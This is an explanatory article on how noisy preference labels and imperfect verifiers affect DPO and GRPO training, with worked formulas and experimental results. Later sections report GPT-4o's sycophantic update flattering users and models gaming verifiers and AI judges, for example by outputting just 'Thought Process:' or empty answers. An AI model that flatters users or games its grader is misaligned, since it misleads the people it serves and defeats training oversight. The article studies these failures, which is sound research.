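To learn from comparisons, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a reward *r*, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Let Δ be the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the other one. A reward model trains on the loss −log σ(Δ), which pushes Δ up. The loss's gradient with respect to Δ has size 1 − σ(Δ), which is close to 1 if the model scores the rejected response much higher and close to 0 if it scores the chosen response much higher.

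The reward model can then train a language model through reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself, with

Δ = *β* log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − *β* log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)].

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why the substitution works in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. For the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty, *β* times the log ratio equals the reward plus a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the constant cancels in Δ.

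### What a flipped pair does

Now measure Δ in favour of the response that is truly better. A correct label raises Δ with a force of 1 − σ(Δ), and a flipped label lowers it with a force of σ(Δ). A flipped pair therefore pushes hardest when the model is confidently right. At flip rate *e*, the average force is

(1 − *e*)(1 − σ(Δ)) − *e*σ(Δ) = 1 − *e* − σ(Δ).

The table works this out for *e* = 0.3.

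| Margin Δ | Push from correct labels | Push from flipped labels | Net | Net with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 0.85 | +0.21 | −0.21 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.08 | −0.26 | −0.18 | +0.12 |

Training settles where σ(Δ) = 0.7, at a margin of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so the noise doesn't hurt a reward model that only has to pick the better response. But with DPO, the margin also determines how often the model writes each response. If *β* = 0.5, a margin of 0.85 means that the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 times what it was at the start. With clean labels that always favoured the same response, this ratio would keep growing.

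The calculation also assumes that the model averages over many similar pairs instead of memorising their labels.

### Losses that allow for flips

Several losses build in a known flip rate. Write ℓ(Δ) for −log σ(Δ), with Δ again measured in favour of the chosen response.

- Conservative DPO (cDPO) is label smoothing: (1 − *e*)ℓ(Δ) + *e*ℓ(−Δ).
- Robust DPO (rDPO), from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), is the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues applied to pairs: [(1 − *e*)ℓ(Δ) − *e*ℓ(−Δ)]/(1 − 2*e*).
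- Unbiased DPO (UDPO), from Wang and colleagues, is equivalent to −log[(1 − *e*)σ(Δ) + *e*σ(−Δ)], where the bracket is the probability of seeing this label if flips can occur.

The losses act very differently on a pair once the model favours one of its two responses. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes Δ towards the label at *e* = 0.3.

| Loss | Model strongly disagrees (Δ = −4) | No preference (Δ = 0) | Model strongly agrees (Δ = 4) |
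|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| rDPO | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| UDPO | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

cDPO smooths labels that the noise has already smoothed, so at *e* = 0.3 training settles at σ(Δ) = 0.58 instead of 0.7. rDPO has the right average, but it keeps pushing each pair towards its label however well the model already fits it. Like the −*p* loss described earlier, UDPO almost ignores labels that the model strongly contradicts.

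All three need an estimate of *e*, but estimates vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5–20% covers most annotation noise, while *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts it at 20–40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so a single rate doesn't fit every pair.

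Wang and colleagues proved that UDPO still finds the right solution if the developer sets *e* too high, but they assume that every pair has a definite right answer. If people really split 80–20 on a pair and the developer sets *e* = 0.3, UDPO trains the model towards treating the majority's choice as certainly right.

Other methods try to identify which individual labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's margin with a running average and weights the pair as probably correct, flipped or tied. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight that stays at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features of the pair, such as length, to predict the chance that its label was flipped.

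These methods can't detect every flipped label. Luo and colleagues proved that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even someone who knew the true reward gap would misjudge whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|gap|)). That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 4. Methods that rely on the model's own margins also can't find mistakes that the model shares with its annotators.

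### What happens when researchers flip the labels

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an AI-labeled dataset, after flipping some of the labels at random. They compared it with the same model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no harm. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate of added flips.

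| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

As expected, cDPO did worse than doing nothing about the noise. The last two methods lost nothing when 30% of the labels were flipped, but it isn't clear that this was because they found the flipped labels. In this experiment, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. The reliability weights did better, but they marked only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so they may be correcting errors already in the data or simply regularising the training.

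Cho and colleagues had more success at detecting flipped pairs. With 20% of pairs flipped, their method ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one 73% of the time. The measured benefit also depends on the judge. On 80 test questions, their 7-billion-parameter model, trained without added flips, beat ordinary DPO 76.9% of the time according to a reward model, but 61.3% of the time according to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

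In other experiments, noise harmed plain DPO by widely varying amounts. The table shows results from Wang and colleagues, who measured win rates against the model before preference training, and from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). The two sets of win rates aren't directly comparable, but the declines are informative.

| Experiment | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
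|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, dialogue | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

Results for the remedies also differ between experiments. On dialogue with 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.8% with DPO, 84.4% with rDPO and 85.6% with UDPO. UDPO also beat DPO when no flips were added. In *On Symmetric Losses*, however, rDPO and DPO performed equally well.

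These flips come on top of errors already in the data. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, randomly flipping 40% of all the labels leaves a margin of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or a total flip rate of 45%. By the rule given earlier, it then takes about 100 of these labels to match one clean label. DPO still improved the models, which shows that these datasets contain a lot of redundancy.

Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 with a 770-million-parameter model, using a larger reward model to define the right answers. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model didn't help, and neither did more dropout, a standard regulariser.

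### Noise that accuracy doesn't reveal

Label noise can weaken a reward model even when its accuracy or scores look good. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score margin between responses halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With half the labels swapped, choosing among 64 responses by reward score was no better than choosing at random, even though the scores of the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

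The harm also depended on which pairs were flipped. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that random flips and flips concentrated on close pairs did similar harm at the same overall rate. One difference is that their close pairs were still more likely than not to have the right label, whereas Wu reversed every pair in the group. That difference doesn't explain why reversing the pairs with the largest margins did so little damage.

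In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.3% on a standard test when trained on clean labels and 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary. Correcting for label noise when training the reward model can improve the final model. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.665 on a safety test after training with an uncorrected reward model and 0.727 with one of the corrected ones.

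### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also needs their rewards to differ. If a language model writes responses X and Y equally often and almost never writes the best one, Z, compare two reward models:

| Reward model | X | Y | Z (best) | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance over likely responses |
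|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Second | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The first reward model ranks everything correctly but gives nearly the same score to the responses that the language model actually writes, so the language model learns very slowly. With the second, it quickly learns to prefer Y to X. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance.

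They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. One version of the true reward kept the same ranking of responses but shrank the differences between their scores. The language model improved more slowly with this version than with reward models that ranked only 59–66% of its own responses correctly. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on those responses correlated at −0.28. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where an inaccurate reward can eventually lower true quality. It also matters more if the reward model only picks the best of several responses, since a perfect ranking is then always optimal.

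Some reward errors can even speed up learning. Suppose a language model writes a mediocre response with a reward of 0.4 half the time, an excellent one with a reward of 1 only 1% of the time, and responses with a reward of 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.21. In the simplest case, training changes the model's score for each response in proportion to the response's probability times its reward above the average. This is 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.79 ≈ 0.008 for the excellent one, so the model first shifts towards the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, only the excellent one's score rises.

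Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that such a detour can last arbitrarily long, and that errors on responses the model rarely writes hardly matter. They used these results to design measures that weight ranking mistakes by how much harm they do. These measures usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes the predictions were still weak.

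### Learning from two poor responses

A preference label only compares two responses, so a pair can be useful even when both responses are poor. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.5. With data from much stronger models, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 63.0.

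When a model learns from a comparison of two responses, the faults they share largely cancel out, so it learns mainly from what makes one better. If it imitates the preferred response, it copies that response's faults too. In a separate test, a model's average score fell from 57.8 to 54.0 when it imitated weak responses, but rose to 59.0 when it instead learned to prefer them to even weaker ones.

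The labels in the main experiment were noisy because Geng and colleagues always marked the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels, but training on GPT-4o's choices instead gave a score of 62.9, no better than training on the original labels.

A controlled test used the number of bold section headings in a response. The original model wrote 5.9 on average.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
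|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The difference between the responses was therefore essential. In the second row, preference training also went far beyond its examples, with the model turning almost every word into a heading. If annotators consistently favour an irrelevant feature, training can exaggerate it in the same way.

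### When annotators want different things

Some disagreement comes from judgments that people don't hold firmly. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses. In 200 trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They missed the swap 91% of the time. But Wu also cites research that found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples, driven by systematic factors rather than random noise.

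Averaging conflicting preferences can produce a preference that nobody holds. For example, half the annotators might like blunt answers and half gentle ones, and both groups might compare every pair of responses equally often.

| Response | Rank for half the annotators | Rank for the other half | Fitted Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gentle | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 | 0.53 |
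| Compromise with a mistake | 3 | 3 | −0.53 |

The reward model ranks the compromise first, although it is nobody's favourite. It also gives blunt and gentle answers the same reward, even though every annotator prefers one to the other. More labels would only make these rewards more precise. If 80% of annotators preferred blunt answers, correcting the labels for a 20% flip rate would treat the other annotators' labels as mistakes and make the preference for bluntness look certain.

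A compromise may be a reasonable default when a model has too little information about what a user wants. When it has enough, developers can record who gave each label and fit separate rewards for different groups. They can then let users choose, or decide openly how to combine the groups, for example by maximising the average or protecting the least satisfied group. However, each reward is then fitted to fewer labels, so random errors matter more.

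Cho and colleagues instead reduce the influence of pairs without a clear winner. This avoids forcing a choice but doesn't give either group what it wants, and their method barely detects real disagreement. The average weight it gave to a tie was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they diverged. Wu suggests asking annotators to deliberate and state their criteria before choosing, which should reduce arbitrary choices but not real differences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* accepts that one default can't suit everyone, and proposes a choice of personalities and more democratic feedback on the default.

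### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, too agreeable. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Newer data and changes to memory may also have contributed. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the causes.

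Changing the weights on two rewards can reverse what training encourages. In an invented example, each step up in flattery lowers the main reward by 2 points and raises the reward from user ratings by 3. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, each step lowers the combined reward by half a point, but with weights of 0.5 each, it raises the combined reward by half a point.

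Careless clicks would have largely cancelled out across ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but a general tendency to reward agreement would not. A lower flip rate wouldn't necessarily have helped, because users may have rated the responses as they felt. Their immediate approval was a poor proxy for their long-term interests, and OpenAI said in its first account that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

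The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It tried the update on a small group of users, and their ratings, choices and usage suggested that they liked it. These measures could share the bias of the training signal, so good results were weak evidence that the model was better. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. There were far fewer testers, but they judged the model's behaviour and not just whether it pleased them, so their doubts were evidence that more user ratings could not have provided.

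## What do wrong rewards do to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning tolerates random errors in rewards fairly well. As long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, training still moves the model towards right answers, only more slowly. Rewards that are wrong in the same way every time are more harmful, because the model learns to produce whatever is rewarded. Surprisingly, even rewards that carry no information raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, but random rewards produced no reliable gain on freshly generated problems.

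### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and made popular with its R1 model. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, typically 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
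4. A gradient step makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right.

| What the verifier does | Advantages of the two right answers | Advantages of the six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.29 each | +1.29 for that one, −0.77 for the rest |
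| Rejects one right answer | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |
| Rejects both right answers | 0 | 0 |

When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it as much as a right one. In the last row, all eight rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens with a perfect verifier if the eight answers are all right or all wrong.

### Why learning follows true positives minus false positives

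Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens on average over many such updates. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. The verifier accepts right answers at the true-positive rate, TPR, and wrong answers at the false-positive rate, FPR. The difference is

*J* = TPR − FPR.

This is the remaining signal from the first section, 1 minus both error rates.

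The average reward in a large group is *m* = *a* TPR + (1 − *a*) FPR, and the standard deviation is *s* = √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Right answers earn TPR on average, which is (1 − *a*)*J* above *m*. Wrong answers earn FPR, which is *aJ* below it. The average advantages are therefore

(1 − *a*)*J*/*s* for right answers and −*aJ*/*s* for wrong ones.

Now suppose a single adjustable number *z* controls the model's accuracy, with *a* = σ(*z*). A small increase in *z* raises the log-probability of a right answer by 1 − *a* times that amount, and lowers that of a wrong answer by *a* times that amount. GRPO multiplies each of these changes by the answer's advantage. Since a share *a* of answers are right, the average push on *z* is

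*a* × (1 − *a*)*J*/*s* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*) × (−*aJ*/*s*) × (−*a*) = *a*(1 − *a*)*J*/*s*.

Accuracy changes by *a*(1 − *a*) for each unit of *z*, so with step size *η*,

rate of change of accuracy = *η* *a*²(1 − *a*)² *J*/*s*.

Every factor except *J* is positive, so the direction depends only on the sign of *J*. Accuracy rises towards 1 if *J* is positive, stays the same on average if *J* is zero, and falls towards 0 if *J* is negative. A verifier that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is very poor, but its *J* is 0.1, so accuracy still rises.

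Noise also slows learning. When *a* = ½ and both error rates are equal, *s* is ½ with or without noise, so learning speed is proportional to *J*. At error rates of 30%, each step makes 40% as much progress, and training takes 2.5 times as long. The slowdown can be much worse near the end of training. With a perfect verifier, nearly all rewards are 1 by then, so *s* is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty on the few remaining wrong answers. False rejections keep *s* large, so cutting the remaining error to a hundredth of its current level takes about 100 times as many steps as the model has already taken, instead of about 10 times.

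The derivation assumes large groups, small steps and a model that sometimes gets the question right. It treats each question separately, so it ignores what the model learns from other questions. It also leaves out the penalty that many developers add for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

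The most doubtful assumption is that the verifier's errors are random. The error rates can also change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no reference answer that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If such a verifier accepted 90% of right answers from both models, *J* (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) would be 0.58 for the weak model and 0.07 for the strong one.

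### A test of the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
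| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at *J* = 0, as predicted, but the collapse in the last row is surprisingly complete for such a small negative *J*. Rad and colleagues suspect that overlong answers contributed, because the training software gave them a reward of zero, which adds false negatives as the model gets worse.

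At *J* = 0.3, a verifier that rejected 70% of right answers did less harm than one that accepted 70% of wrong ones. The formula predicts this order for a model that is right 13% of the time. Such a model rarely gets rewards from the first verifier but often gets them from the second, so *s* is 0.19 with the first and 0.44 with the second. *J*/*s* is therefore more than twice as large with the first. The difference is smaller with only eight answers per group, because many groups get no reward from the first verifier.

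In Rad and colleagues' experiment, all the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones in accuracy when training ended after 1,410 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that noisy runs would eventually catch up, which is what they mean by describing the effect of noise as "rate, not fate".

### Fresh errors cost little

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a chosen probability, whether to invert every test result for all 16 answers in the group. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, with a small penalty for answers without a proper code block. With clean rewards, it rose from 48.7 before training to 90.0 at its best.

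| Groups inverted | Change in best score, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

A model's best score overstates its performance because it comes from whichever checkpoint happened to score highest in each run. Averages of two fixed late checkpoints gave similar results, with losses of less than 1 point up to 20% noise and about 2 points at 30%. The interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible. At 50% noise, the test results carried no information on average, but the penalty for missing code was still informative, which may be why the model improved on its starting score.

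Inverting the rewards of a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It replaces each reward *r* with 1 − *r*, which exactly reverses the advantages, so if a fraction *e* of groups is inverted, the average update is 1 − 2*e* times the clean one. When all 16 answers to a problem are right, inverting the group leaves the rewards equal and the model unchanged. Flipping the reward for only one of those answers gives it an advantage of −3.87, which pushes the model strongly away from a right answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped, 81% of groups contain at least one error.

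Flipping single verdicts also did more harm in the experiments. At a rate of 10%, flipping single answers lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, and flipping single test results lowered it to 85.4. These figures come from two runs each. A verifier's independent mistakes are more like single flips than whole-group flips, so the loss of under 1 point from whole-group flips at 20% is an optimistic estimate of the loss a real verifier would cause.

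Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 87.1, compared with 70.4 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true score peaked early and then fell to 65.2, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of right answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each judge was tested in only one run, and the experiment didn't show which mistakes the model had exploited.

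### Wrong answer keys cost more

Errors in an answer key are persistent. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 math problems with wrong answer keys. The wrong answers came from the same model, so it already tended to give them.

The model trained with wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower than one trained with correct keys on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. It scored 10.0 points lower on the harder AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for presenting its answer in the required format. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, starting from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

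With wrong keys of this kind, the model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the rewarded answers were ones it already tended to give. Its answers became shorter and less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Keys containing random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. This is likely because the few rewards went to lucky guesses, since the model rarely reaches such a number through sound reasoning. In a group of 16 answers, a single rewarded answer has an advantage of +3.87, so a few lucky guesses can have a large effect.

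Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of real human errors using BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions, each paired with a database query meant to answer it. They checked 600 of the pairs and corrected 372. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original pairs than on the corrected ones.

### Tolerance depends on what the model already knows

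In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used persistent errors. They replaced the right answer with the model's most common wrong answer for a set share of 2,048 training questions. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with correct answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, began to do worse at 50%.

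Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since the Qwen models had seen much more mathematics. Llama's rewards rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answer keys, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Its reasoning often failed to support its answers even when they were right.

They tested this explanation by changing what a 3-billion-parameter Llama model knew before reinforcement learning began. One change was further pretraining on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text. The other was fine-tuning on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. With 70% wrong keys, the results were:

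| Preparation | Further pretraining on mathematics | No further pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on full reasoning | Largest improvement | No meaningful improvement |
| Fine-tuned on solutions only | Modest improvement | No meaningful improvement |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise the training on full reasoning, which was necessary for substantial gains across their experiments as a whole. With noisy rewards, however, the further pretraining seems to have mattered more, since neither kind of fine-tuning helped without it.

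Fresh noise also affects model families differently. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though *J* is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Why the experiments disagree

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question half the time, one popular wrong answer 20% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. *J* on that question depends on how the reward is wrong.

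| Error | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Flips 30% of verdicts afresh | 70% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Key contains an answer the model never gives | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Key contains the popular wrong answer | 0% | 40% | −0.4 |

If 30% of questions like this one had the popular wrong answer as their key, the average *J* would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.58. This is higher than the 0.4 from fresh flips, but the average is misleading because training would push the model toward the wrong answer on 30% of questions, and more training would only reinforce it. Fresh flips still push the model toward the right answer on every question. A model trained on wrong keys can still get those questions right if the method it learns from the other 70% outweighs the wrong key, which is easier if it already knows the subject well. This fits the advantage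 that Rahman and colleagues found for models with more relevant pretraining.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Rahman and colleagues mainly looked at whether a model still improved with wrong keys, while Zhu and Kang measured how much worse it did than with clean ones. A model can improve a good deal with wrong keys and still score several points lower than it would have with clean ones. The question sets also differed. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it had some chance of finding the right method on each.

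A wrong key affects one question, but some verifiers make mistakes that a model can trigger on any question. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "python". When it instead accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much reward it gained from using it. A verifier with a low initial error rate can therefore still lead to collapse.

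AI judges have similar weaknesses. In another study in the review, a judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning were about to follow, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In a third study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. These tricks are narrower than learning what a grader tends to approve in general, but both come from rewarding the model for the grader's approval instead of for being correct.

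Some reward errors that look exploitable do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Reward during training was 8.4 points higher with these tests than with stricter ones, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.2 points.

### How can random rewards help?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, even though random rewards have a *J* of zero and shouldn't improve a model. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Similar training often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

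An understated starting score accounts for some of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is sensitive to how a question is presented, so a poor prompt makes it look worse than it is. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by a chip company's researchers, notes that critics put the starting accuracy at 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. If the final scores are right, the higher starting point reduces the gain from random rewards to 6.5 points and from true rewards to 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require beating what ordinary prompting achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt improved the same model's performance by 19.4% without training.

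### Does clipping strengthen old habits?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move each word's probability. Typically, positive advantages stop raising a word's probability once it is more than 20% above its old value, and negative advantages stop lowering it once it is more than 20% below.

Random rewards raise and lower a word's probability equally often, but clipping can upset the balance. Suppose the clipping limits are 20% above and below the starting probability. If a word starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.68 matters. Below that limit, clipping removes the updates that would lower the probability but keeps those that would raise it. On average, the word therefore becomes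 more likely, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing computer code without running it. Under random and other uninformative rewards, the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. If answers that use the habit are more often correct, strengthening it raises the score even though the rewards carry no information about correctness, while a model without a helpful habit gains nothing.

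Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They derived limits on the size of the clipping effect and concluded it is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model related to Qwen, contrary to the earlier finding that the effect rarely extends beyond Qwen. Most of their tests used MATH-500, so these results can't show whether the gains would appear on new questions.

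### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each test question and asked them to continue. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest of the question word for word, and how often it answered correctly without seeing the whole question.

| Test | Model | Rest of question reproduced | Right answer given |
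|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 1.0% |

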